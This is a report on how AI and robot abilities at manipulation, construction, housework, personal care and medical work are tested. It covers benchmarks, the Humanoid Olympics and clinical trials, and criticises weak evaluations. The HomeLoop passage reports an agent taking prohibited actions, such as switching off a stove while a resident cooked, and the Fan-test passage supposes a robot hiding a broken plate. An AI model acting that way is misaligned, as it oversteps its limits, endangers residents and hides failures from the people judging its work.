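Lifting a box off a shelf requires one of these skills, while plugging in a connector requires all five. RLWRLD reduced thousands of tasks it had observed in workplaces to 18 basic ones, represented by about 80 test cases. Ryu and colleagues claim that these cover the large majority of handling work in manufacturing, logistics and services, but their article gives no figures to support this. BriefGlance reports that developers will be able to test robots in simulation and then check the results on real ones.

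No DexBench scores seem to be public yet, but RLWRLD's results for its own model, RLDX-1, suggest what to check when they appear. The company advertises a success rate of 86.8%, against about 40% for two competitors. R&D World notes that this figure comes from the type of robot on which the company had trained the model. On a different humanoid, according to the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), the model succeeded in only 50% of attempts to pick out a soft doll from three objects and put it in a box. The competitors managed 41.7% and 37.5%. These percentages would fit 12, 10 and 9 successes in 24 attempts each, and if so, the lead could easily be due to chance.

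The model's results in a simulated kitchen give more reason to doubt a test built from basic tasks. RLDX-1 did better than all five models RLWRLD compared it with, but its completion rate fell from 67.3% on tasks that required a single skill to 19.0% on multi-step tasks of kinds it had trained on and 5.6% on unfamiliar multi-step tasks. A buyer who checked only the basic tasks could badly overestimate how much of a job the robot would finish. RLWRLD also sells a model that people will measure with the test it designs, so scores from independent testers would be much more convincing than its own.

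### Construction

Construction involves most of these difficulties at once, on a site that changes every day. Rivière and Denain found that construction robots mostly do single steps, such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying. Other machines mark a building's layout on the floor, smooth the joints between sheets of drywall, or dig trenches without a driver. These steps suit machines because they are repetitive and other workers can prepare the area first.

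A construction machine's speed on one task can overstate how much labour it saves. Suppose a drywall crew spends 100 hours on one floor of a building, including 40 hours finishing the joints. A machine that finishes joints four times as fast as a worker would take 10 hours. If someone has to watch it throughout and spend another 5 hours moving it and setting it up, the crew still works 75 hours, which saves only a quarter of the labour. Measuring only the area finished per hour would overstate the saving, as would counting a bricklaying machine's bricks per hour on a long straight wall while masons did the corners.

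A whole trade involves much more than its most repetitive step. An electrician who wires a new house, for example, has to:

- read the drawings and notice where the building differs from them
- agree with the plumber on who gets the space behind a wall
- carry cable and tools past other people's materials, perhaps before the stairs are finished
- drill through timber without weakening it
- pull flexible cable around corners, often by feel
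- connect the sockets, switches and distribution board
- test every circuit, trace any faults and satisfy an inspector
- return after the plasterers have finished and repair whatever they damaged

The computer-cable test covers a small part of construction work, but no benchmark of whole construction jobs seems to exist. Epoch AI's review discusses construction but doesn't grade any construction task, and DexBench draws its cases from other industries.

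Construction has practical exams, and testers could give a robot the same exam as an apprentice. An OECD study from 2022, *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, suggests this approach. For the study, 12 computer scientists estimated whether AI could do 13 tasks from exams that certify workers in six occupations, including nursing and metalwork but no building trade. Their average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%, and was generally lower for physical tasks than for reasoning and language. These estimates were only opinions, and they seem to have depended partly on wording, since tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings.

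Davis's objection to human exams would be especially important here. An examiner can hold a wiring exam in a tidy workshop because they can expect any apprentice to be able to climb a ladder and step over a pile of timber. A robot might pass that exam but be unable to reach the wall on a real site. A fair test would need several unfinished buildings, other people at work in them, and an inspector who doesn't know which rooms the robot wired.

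### Could an AI that does remote work operate machines?

Some people expect machines to take over most physical work soon after AI can do all remote work. People already operate cranes, drones and robots from a distance by watching images from the machine and sending back commands, and an AI that could do all remote work should be able to do this too. People also become competent with unfamiliar machines after some practice, so an AI that learns equally well should need no more practice than they do.

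Demonstrations of remotely operated robots support this argument, even though Epoch AI's scale rightly excludes them. If a person wearing a headset can make a robot load a dishwasher, the robot's body can do the task and only autonomous control is missing.

The argument depends largely on whether "all remote work" includes operating machines. If it does, the conclusion is true almost by definition, but high scores on office tests don't show that such an AI is close, because neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index includes tasks like driving an excavator. If "remote work" means only office work, the argument needs evidence that skill at office work transfers to controlling machines.

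Anthropic tested language models on robot arms and found that they did far worse when they controlled an arm directly than when they supervised a program trained to turn camera images and instructions into movements. The supervised program still did worse than the program alone, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest models did help on tasks that the program couldn't do alone. Language models may therefore be useful first for planning and catching mistakes, while other software controls the arm.

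Figure's design divides the work in a similar way. Tech Times reports that the part of the system that interprets the scene and plans the next step runs 7 to 9 times a second, while the part that controls the joints runs 200 times a second. An AI that is excellent at remote work might take over the slower part but be too slow to control the joints.

There is also direct evidence of transfer in robots. *SimToolReal*, by Kedia, Lum and colleagues, trained a single control program in simulation and then used it on a real robot with tools it had never handled, from thin markers to thick hammers, without further training. This is progress, but learning to use a new hammer is a much smaller step than learning a trade. RLDX-1's score of 5.6% on unfamiliar multi-step tasks probably better indicates how far robots still have to go.

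The argument is strongest for vehicles and heavy machines, where an AI mainly has to replace the operator's eyes and decisions, and where small errors often do no harm. Driverless mining trucks already do this without an AI that can do all remote work. The argument is much weaker for pulling cable through a wall or fastening a bolt behind a panel, because the worker depends on touch and the robot may have no equivalent. Software that solved these problems could spread within days, but factories would still have to build the robots. Epoch AI likewise argues in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that production would take time to catch up even if robots' abilities jumped overnight.

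## Housework and personal care

A company can rebuild a warehouse to suit its robots, but hardly anyone would do that to their kitchen. A robot's ability to transfer its skills to unfamiliar settings therefore matters more in tests of housework than in tests of factory work. Tests of personal care must also account for the person receiving it, who moves, feels pain and may refuse help.

### Coffee and a candlelit dinner

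In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never". His reason, according to ABC News' *Three Minutes With Steve Wozniak*, was that people spend 10 or 20 years learning the skills involved, such as finding their way around a house and opening doors. Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned the prediction into the coffee test in 2012. As quoted by MIRI, the test requires a robot to enter an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee. Wozniak has also challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house, according to Assembly Magazine.

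The coffee test sets no time limit and doesn't specify how many houses the robot has to visit. A robot that made coffee once with a pod machine would arguably pass, though this would be little evidence that it could make coffee in a kitchen with a stovetop pot.

Jim Fan, a robotics researcher at NVIDIA, proposed a broader test in a 2025 talk. In his physical Turing test, someone leaves a house in a mess after a party and comes home the next day to find the rooms tidy and a candlelit dinner ready. The machine passes if they can't tell whether a person or a machine did the work.

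Fan's test covers much of what a paid housekeeper does and gives the robot a whole day, which allows for slow work. But the judge sees only the result, so a robot might pass even if it broke a plate and hid the pieces in the bin, or if a person controlled it remotely. A fair version would need a recording of the work and an inventory of the house.

### Finding the mug and placing it

Robots can still fail at steps people barely notice. RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens, includes the task of putting a mug under the spout of a coffee machine. *CAPEX* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts, and in 6 of 20 with a method that adapts its reasoning to experience. The mug had to end up within 4 cm of the right spot horizontally, and each attempt could last up to 30 seconds.

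A different system, in *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), moved objects from the sink to the counter in 29 of 30 attempts, but placed the mug in only 5 of 30 and turned off the stove in 4 of 30. It failed every attempt to fetch toasted bread or arrange a tea set. *RoboCasa365* (2026) describes similar failures. Its best model often turned on the wrong burner, dropped a bowl just before it reached the microwave, or picked up a pan without tipping the food onto the plate. Small knobs require precision, and tipping a pan requires a fast movement unlike most others in the training data.

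Simulated scores help show which steps are harder than others, but they aren't a reliable guide to how well the best physical robots perform, because those robots have different bodies and training.

Planning is also difficult when a chore is long. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested planning on long household tasks and found that even top models reached only 59% of the goals and fully completed 16% of the tasks. A robot that tidied most of a house but didn't make dinner would reach most of its goals and still fail Fan's test. For a short chore such as making tea, planning is probably the easier part. Roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American that working out the order of steps for tea is easy, and that picking up the teapot and filling it is hard.

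The real-robot results closest to the coffee test come from Physical Intelligence. Its *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's general model makes espresso about as well as an earlier model specialised for the task. The company calls this performance "out of the box", meaning without extra training for that task. But the general model had already learned from the specialised model's espresso-making, so the result doesn't show that it could use a stranger's machine.

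Its experiment with an air fryer is more relevant. When told only to load a sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several sessions, the company trained another part of the system to generate the instructions, and the robot could then work without a person's help. This is similar to teaching a new housekeeper, but a housekeeper would seldom need several lessons.

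Accounts differ on how unfamiliar the air fryer was to the robot. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public data set, and called them quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the public data show a robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a potato. A householder wouldn't care where the skill came from, but it matters for predicting whether the robot can use the next appliance, which may have no close match in the data.

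### The Humanoid Olympic Games

Benjie Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025) set out a more specific list of chores. Holson performed 15 of them himself and offered medals to the first robots to do them. He chose chores that he thought would require more than robots could learn from demonstrations at the time. Robots had little control over individual fingers, no sense of touch, and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 cm.

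| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Push through a self-closing door: unclaimed | Pull open a self-closing door and go through: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Fix a dress shirt's sleeve, hang it up and fasten a button: unclaimed |
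| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key from a key ring: Physical Intelligence, in an easier version |
| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off its own hand: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

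Holson expected robots to do some of the bronze tasks within a month or two, most of the silver and gold ones in the following six months, and the hardest within a year and a half. In his original post, he was more cautious about the dress shirt, which he put 3 to 10 years away. By late December, Physical Intelligence had shown its robots doing 11 of the 15 tasks, by Scientific American's count.

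That count seems to include the orange, which the robot peeled with a metal tool. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) calls this a rule violation and doesn't claim it as a success, so the strict total is ten. The robot picked up the key from a table, whereas Holson's task begins with someone dropping the key ring into its hand, and he still lists that version as unclaimed. Even so, robots from three companies or institutes did most of the list about a year sooner than he had expected.

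The company started with a model already trained broadly on robot movement, then trained it on hundreds of remote-controlled demonstrations of each task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of recordings. A comparison model without the earlier robot training failed every task and made 9% progress on average, against 72% for the main model. Cameras near the fingers showed the knife bending and the bread squashing, which allowed the model to estimate force.

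The main model's average success rate was 52%, but a medal required only one successful video. If a robot succeeds half of the time, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Even a robot that succeeds on one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. Holson's rules banned cuts and remote control, and allowed robots up to ten times as long as he had taken, but they didn't set a minimum success rate.

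They also didn't require robots to transfer a skill to new objects or settings. Holson warned that the same robot might fail with a different sock, table or lighting, and that each step towards more general ability seems to need about ten times as much data. The results therefore show that a company can teach a robot a chosen chore within days or weeks, which is useful to a laundry but much less useful to a household with hundreds of different chores.

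Holson still shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He expects most of that time to be spent making them reliable, as it was at Waymo. Its cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

He then published a harder set in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
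| Tools | Clean up ketchup and leave no residue | Hammer in a nail | Throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it | Sort a hand of playing cards |
| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the trash | Get into a car and buckle up |

Some of these tasks correct weaknesses in the first set. Commenters had complained that robots could pass the cleaning tasks by waving a sponge, so the ketchup task requires that the counter end up clean. Other tasks require speed or strength, which the first set hardly tested. Holson relaxed one rule by allowing sped-up videos, because companies rarely post any other kind. The duvet cover task has a generous time limit of 46 minutes.

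No winners of the second set seem to have been announced. At a separate event, humanoids broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails, according to a headline summary of Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). That suggests the silver tool task was still hard in August 2026, at least for the robots at that event.

### Robots in real homes

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded six household tasks on their five-stage scale, which runs from early research to commercial use.

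| Task | Stage | Best evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use on mixed clothing |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Clothes put away and beds made in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success on the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Dishwasher loaded and started, pans and counters cleaned | One robot that does the whole job |
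| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Bag carried out of a building by lift | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | The whole task, done badly | Avoiding leaves and spills |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Meat grilled, an omelette and a sandwich made | Pasta, salad, and learning new recipes from a few demonstrations |

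Laundry automation has advanced furthest where the items are uniform. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. A commercial laundry could use such a machine to take over a worker's towel folding, but a family would also need it to find clothes left around the house.

The cooking criterion is unusually demanding because the robot has to learn a new recipe from fewer than ten demonstrations. A robot that cooked 20 recipes perfectly but couldn't learn another would fail, though it might replace a cook in a canteen with a fixed menu. More recent cooking demonstrations divide the work. In *τ0-VLA* (2026), one robot prepares tomatoes and egg, another cooks them, and the researchers score the two stages separately, although a score for the whole dish would be more useful to someone who wants a cooked meal.

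Speed matters less at home than in a warehouse, since a robot can fold for hours while the owner is at work. Reliability in unfamiliar homes matters more. *π0.7* improved on the earlier laundry results by folding T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The Decoder reports an 80% success rate, the same as for experienced human operators controlling those arms for the first time. The operators had to work through heavy arms with clumsy grippers, so the result doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a person using their own hands.

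*HomeLoop* (2026) tested how well an AI agent's performance carried over between simulated homes. Of the 11 tasks that Google's model Gemma passed in the main house, it failed nine in at least one other home. It also took prohibited actions, such as switching off the stove while a resident was cooking, in seven of the eight homes where the researchers tested that task, though it had taken none in the main house. Testing only in the main house would have made the agent look more capable and safer than it was.

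Customers can already order NEO, a $20,000 humanoid home robot from the American company 1X. When the Wall Street Journal tried it for a day in October 2025, it did nothing without a human operator, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from November 2026, reports that early owners' robots can do only basic chores alone. For anything else, owners can book an employee to control the robot through a virtual-reality headset, though cooking is blocked at first.

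NEO could make a house look tidy enough to pass Fan's test even if an operator in an office controlled it for the difficult parts. To measure how much human work the robot replaced, a tester would have to record the operator's time on each chore and subtract it from the time a housekeeper would have spent.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index. This is compatible with a 95% success rate on T-shirts, because an average across many chores depends mainly on which chores are included.

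### Tests of robots that touch people

None of Epoch AI's household tasks involves caring for a person. The closest task in its review is transporting someone through a building. Autonomous wheelchairs already carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, possibly along fixed routes. But someone who can't stand first needs help getting into the wheelchair, which is often the hard part for a nursing assistant.

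A carer who lifts a person has to support a weight that shifts and may suddenly resist. Washing requires a light touch on fragile skin. When the carer dresses someone, the sleeve hides the arm, and pulling too hard on a stiff elbow can injure it. Feeding has to be timed to when the person is ready to swallow. Throughout, the carer may notice a new bruise, or notice that someone who usually talks has gone quiet.

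Researchers have built benchmarks for some of these tasks. The best known is probably *Assistive Gym* (2020), by Zackory Erickson and colleagues, which simulates six: scratching an itch, bathing someone in bed, feeding, giving a drink, dressing, and moving an arm. The simulated person can have a tremor, weak muscles or stiff joints, and the robot loses points for pressing too hard or spilling. But the tasks are much narrower than their names suggest. "Bathing" means wiping marked points on an arm, without water, and "dressing" means pulling one sleeve of a hospital gown over an arm. None involves lifting someone out of bed. *RCareWorld* (2022) added furnished homes and models of people with various disabilities, designed with advice from carers and therapists.

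Tests with real people are still narrow. In *One Policy to Dress Them All* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a robot pulled sleeves onto the arms of 17 people in 510 trials, covering 86% of the arm's length on average. That is impressive for soft fabric on varied bodies, but a carer would still have to pull up many of the sleeves and put on the rest of the clothes.

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-Assisted Feeding System for Out-of-Lab Use* (2025), by Amal Nanavati and colleagues, describes people with motor impairments who used a robotic arm to eat in places such as a cafeteria and an office. One of them also used it at home for ten meals over five days. The person eating controls the arm, so this tests independence as much as automation. Someone else still has to prepare the food and set up the robot.

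Noticing that something is wrong is the least tested of these skills. *HomeLoop* includes a resident's fall and a false fall alert, but a fall is sudden and obvious. Rodney Brooks's elder-care robot would have to recognise slow changes in one man over many years. A shorter test could have a nurse examine residents independently and count the problems the robot had missed. New problems may be rare, so even this trial would have to be long.

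### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has subsidised care robots for years because it has many old people and too few care workers. The anthropologist James Wright studied a nursing home that tried three of them, and describes the results in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Hug was a machine for lifting residents, Paro was a furry robotic seal, and Pepper was a small humanoid that led exercise sessions.

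The care workers stopped using Hug after a few days. Wheeling it from room to room took time they would rather have spent with residents, and it could lift only a few of them comfortably. When Pepper led exercises, a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. Paro was more popular, but one resident became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. Overall, the robots gave the staff extra work, since someone had to move, clean and supervise them.

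Wright's study covered one nursing home, whose machines were much less capable than current robots. Hug also needed a carer to operate it, so the study did not test autonomous lifting. It is more useful as evidence that a demonstration of one lift can leave out most of the work of using a machine. A test of a lifting robot should time everything from the moment a resident asks to get up, including fetching the robot and putting it away.

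Larger studies found that robots and staff tend to increase together. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) used a 2017 survey of 860 Japanese nursing homes and found that homes with robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty keeping staff. Because growing homes might buy more robots, the economists used differences in regional subsidies to estimate the robots' own effect. Their later study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), followed homes over time. Employment and retention again rose with robot adoption, most strongly for monitoring robots, such as sensors that detect when someone leaves their bed. Homes that adopted robots also used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers.

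These results count against the idea that care robots have begun to replace carers, but they don't show that robots save no labour. Suppose a home wants 50 care workers and can find only 44. If bed sensors reduce night rounds and fewer people quit, the home may reach 47. Its staff would have grown even though monitoring each resident takes less staff time. Headcount is therefore a misleading measure during a labour shortage. Staff hours per resident at the same quality of care would be a better one.

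### Is a person's company part of the job?

The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) that robots can't meet old people's social and emotional needs. They worried even about robots that clean floors, because a human cleaner may be one of the few people a resident talks to. On this view, a robot that washes someone perfectly does only part of a carer's job.

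Others see the human presence as a drawback. Some people would rather have a machine help them use the toilet than a stranger or a daughter, and someone with a feeding robot can eat without feeling hurried. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, *Automation in Everyday Life*, 41% of American adults said they would be interested in a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative, and 59% said they wouldn't. Hardly any of them had encountered such a robot, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would choose after a month with a good one.

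AI Impacts tells survey participants to ignore advantages that come simply from being human. This is reasonable for a test of physical ability, but it could count a nursing assistant's job as fully automatable even if most residents were miserable without human care. The opposite rule, that care has to come from a person, would make every machine fail by definition. A trial could instead let residents try both kinds of care and then choose between them, at prices that reflect what each costs to provide. Residents with severe dementia may be unable to choose, so testers would have to watch them for distress and refusal, and check later whether they had become more withdrawn.

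The trial would also have to count the human time that remains. Suppose a carer spends 40 minutes helping a woman wash and dress, and they talk throughout. A robot then takes over all the physical work. If she prefers to be alone with the robot, it replaces all 40 minutes. If she is happy with a 15-minute visit afterwards, it replaces 25 minutes, or about 63%. If she wants someone beside her the whole time, it saves no carer time.

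## Medical work

Researchers have tested AI in medicine for longer, and in more stages, than in almost any other occupation. They started with doctors' exams, then moved to written questions from patients, conversations with actors playing patients, and finally real clinics. Each new stage added a part of the job that earlier tests had left out, and AI's advantage over doctors generally shrank as a result.

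### Licensing exams

Doctors in the US have to pass a national licensing exam that consists mostly of multiple-choice questions. A typical question describes a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. Passing requires roughly 60% correct answers. Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% on questions of this type in late 2022, and its successor scored 86.5% a few months later. Current models answer nearly all of them correctly, so the exams can no longer measure much further improvement.

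A licensing board can rely on such an exam because the candidates have also spent years treating patients under supervision. Until 2020, American candidates had to interview and examine actors playing patients too. The organisers then dropped that part and left medical schools to check those skills. A model can therefore pass today's exam without being able to interview or examine a patient.

The questions also contain information that a doctor would normally have to gather. Somebody has already asked the patient the right things, left out most of the irrelevant answers and translated the rest into medical terms.

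### Graded conversations

OpenAI's HealthBench, from May 2025, uses 5,000 realistic conversations about health instead of exam questions. OpenAI created the conversations and about 48,000 marking criteria with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. An answer might gain points under one criterion for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, and lose points under another for giving a wrong dose. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. GPT-4.1 marks the answers, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

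OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60, nearly twice GPT-4o's score in August 2024. Doctors could improve the answers of 2024 models by editing them, but the models of April 2025 outscored doctors without any editing. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, so the format may favour AI. Average scores also don't show how bad the worst answers are. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance falls by a third when testers ask a model the same question many times and count only its worst answer.

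HealthBench Professional, a harder version released in 2026, covers consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors who were trying to make the models fail. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

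OpenAI built this test, ran its competitors' models itself and had GPT-5.4 mark the answers. A bigger reason for caution is that doctors with unlimited time got less than half the points, so the criteria probably reward many things that a competent doctor wouldn't bother to write down. A model that outscores the doctors writes more complete answers, which is only weak evidence that it would treat patients better.

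OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also used human judges. In 3,500 reviews, a panel of doctors compared models' answers with other doctors' answers. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the doctors on every criterion and found that it missed fewer warning signs. This makes it less likely that the models' lead comes only from how an automated marker scores answers, though the doctors they were compared with still had to answer in writing, without seeing the patient.

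Before launching the clinicians' version, OpenAI had doctors check 6,924 conversations from their daily work, and the doctors rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. At that rate, a doctor who asked 20 questions a day would get a bad answer about once every 12 or 13 working days. That is probably tolerable if the doctor notices the bad answers.

### Consultations with actors

Medical schools often test students with actors who play patients while examiners mark the conversation. Google used this format to test its Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), Tao Tu and colleagues had actors present 159 cases in text chats to AMIE or to one of 20 primary care doctors. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures. AMIE had to choose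 its own questions, a skill that neither an exam nor HealthBench fully tests.

Doctors rarely diagnose strangers by typing, though, and they did better when Google DeepMind tested consultations by video. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a 2026 study with 20 invented cases, 10 doctors playing the patients and 120 consultations. The AI corrected one patient's inhaler technique and guided others through movements that revealed a shoulder injury. But experienced doctors still did better overall, particularly at noticing warning signs and conducting physical examinations. The same system had scored 73.3% on written questions about medicines, compared with 61.3% for primary care doctors with reference books, so the written test alone would have misled a hospital deciding who should see the patient.

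### Testing a model without its user

Members of the public may not know which symptoms matter, unlike actors, who learn their symptoms from a script and answer clearly. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues, mostly at Oxford, measured how much difference this makes.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

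| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with and without a chatbot chose the right response about equally often, but those without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information got lost in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Even when a model had named the right condition, users often failed to include it in their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of those were correct, so users had to guess which to believe. When two people described the same kind of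 brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the models told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting, and someone with a real headache might try harder. Even so, the experiment shows that a model's score on a complete written case measures its medical knowledge and little else. To replace a doctor, AI would also have to get the facts from a confused patient and make sure the patient leaves knowing what to do.

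Testers can't avoid the problem by simulating the users. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the results were better than those of real people and only weakly related to them. Pairing the AI with a professional doesn't necessarily help. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

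A newer experiment suggests that better design can help, though it tested something different. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either an ordinary chatbot or one of two versions designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Users of the designed versions more often felt prepared and knew what to ask. However, the study compared chatbots with each other, and feeling prepared doesn't mean that someone has reached the right conclusion.

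### Trials with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. The 100 adults, who had urgent but non-emergency problems, chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointments. A doctor watched every chat by screen-sharing, ready to interrupt, but never had to. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

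Eight weeks later, the researchers established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who went to their appointments, and its first choice was right for 56%. Other doctors, who didn't know whose work they were judging, rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about as highly as the human doctors', but found the human doctors' plans more practical and better value for money.

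This trial is much closer to a doctor's job than an exam is, but it didn't compare AMIE and the human doctors on equal terms. The doctors could examine the patient, which helped them, and most of those who answered the survey had read AMIE's transcript or summary. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement that AMIE's suggestions may have influenced. AMIE tended to be more accurate in those cases, although that may be because they were easier. The trial also excluded pregnancy and mental health problems.

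None of the 100 chats was interrupted, but the true interruption rate could still be as high as about 3%. A doctor watched each chat from start to finish, so this version of AMIE couldn't have saved any medical labour.

KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model diagnosed real emergency department patients more accurately than two experienced doctors when all three had only the written records. However, someone had written those records after seeing the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, also doubted that the model would do as well with records from a month-long hospital stay.

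A correct diagnosis can also cost too much. In a comparison on 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by large language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by doctors (Cheng, 2026, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*). Microsoft's diagnostic system, which simulates a panel of experts working through a case step by step, reportedly chose cheaper tests than doctors did (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*). Cost therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers set up the system. Microsoft's system was also reportedly more than twice as accurate as generalists (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*), but the cases were simulated and complex, and a generalist would refer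 many such patients to a specialist.

The largest trials took place in Kenya, where a tool called AI Consult warns clinicians about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool at clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI, whose staff took part in the study, reports that across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

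A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but aren't doctors. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range for this estimate ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors may hardly change this outcome.

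Both trials compared clinicians with and without AI, so neither tested replacement. An earlier review of the same tool gives some idea of what would happen without the clinician. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, doctors found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 ended up in the final records, so clinicians kept out roughly four in ten. The visits took place in 2024, so a current model would probably do better, but the share of harmful advice that clinicians let through is worth measuring in any new trial.

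### Radiology, ten years after Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He considered it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing.

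By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI systems for radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. Most of them look for a few specific things on one type of scan, such as bleeding in the brain or a broken wrist, and mark the spot or move the scan to the top of the queue. A hospital would need dozens of these systems to cover a day's work, and they would still not cover rare diseases. With a few exceptions, a radiologist still reads the scan and signs the report. In 2022 European regulators allowed ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, to report healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist.

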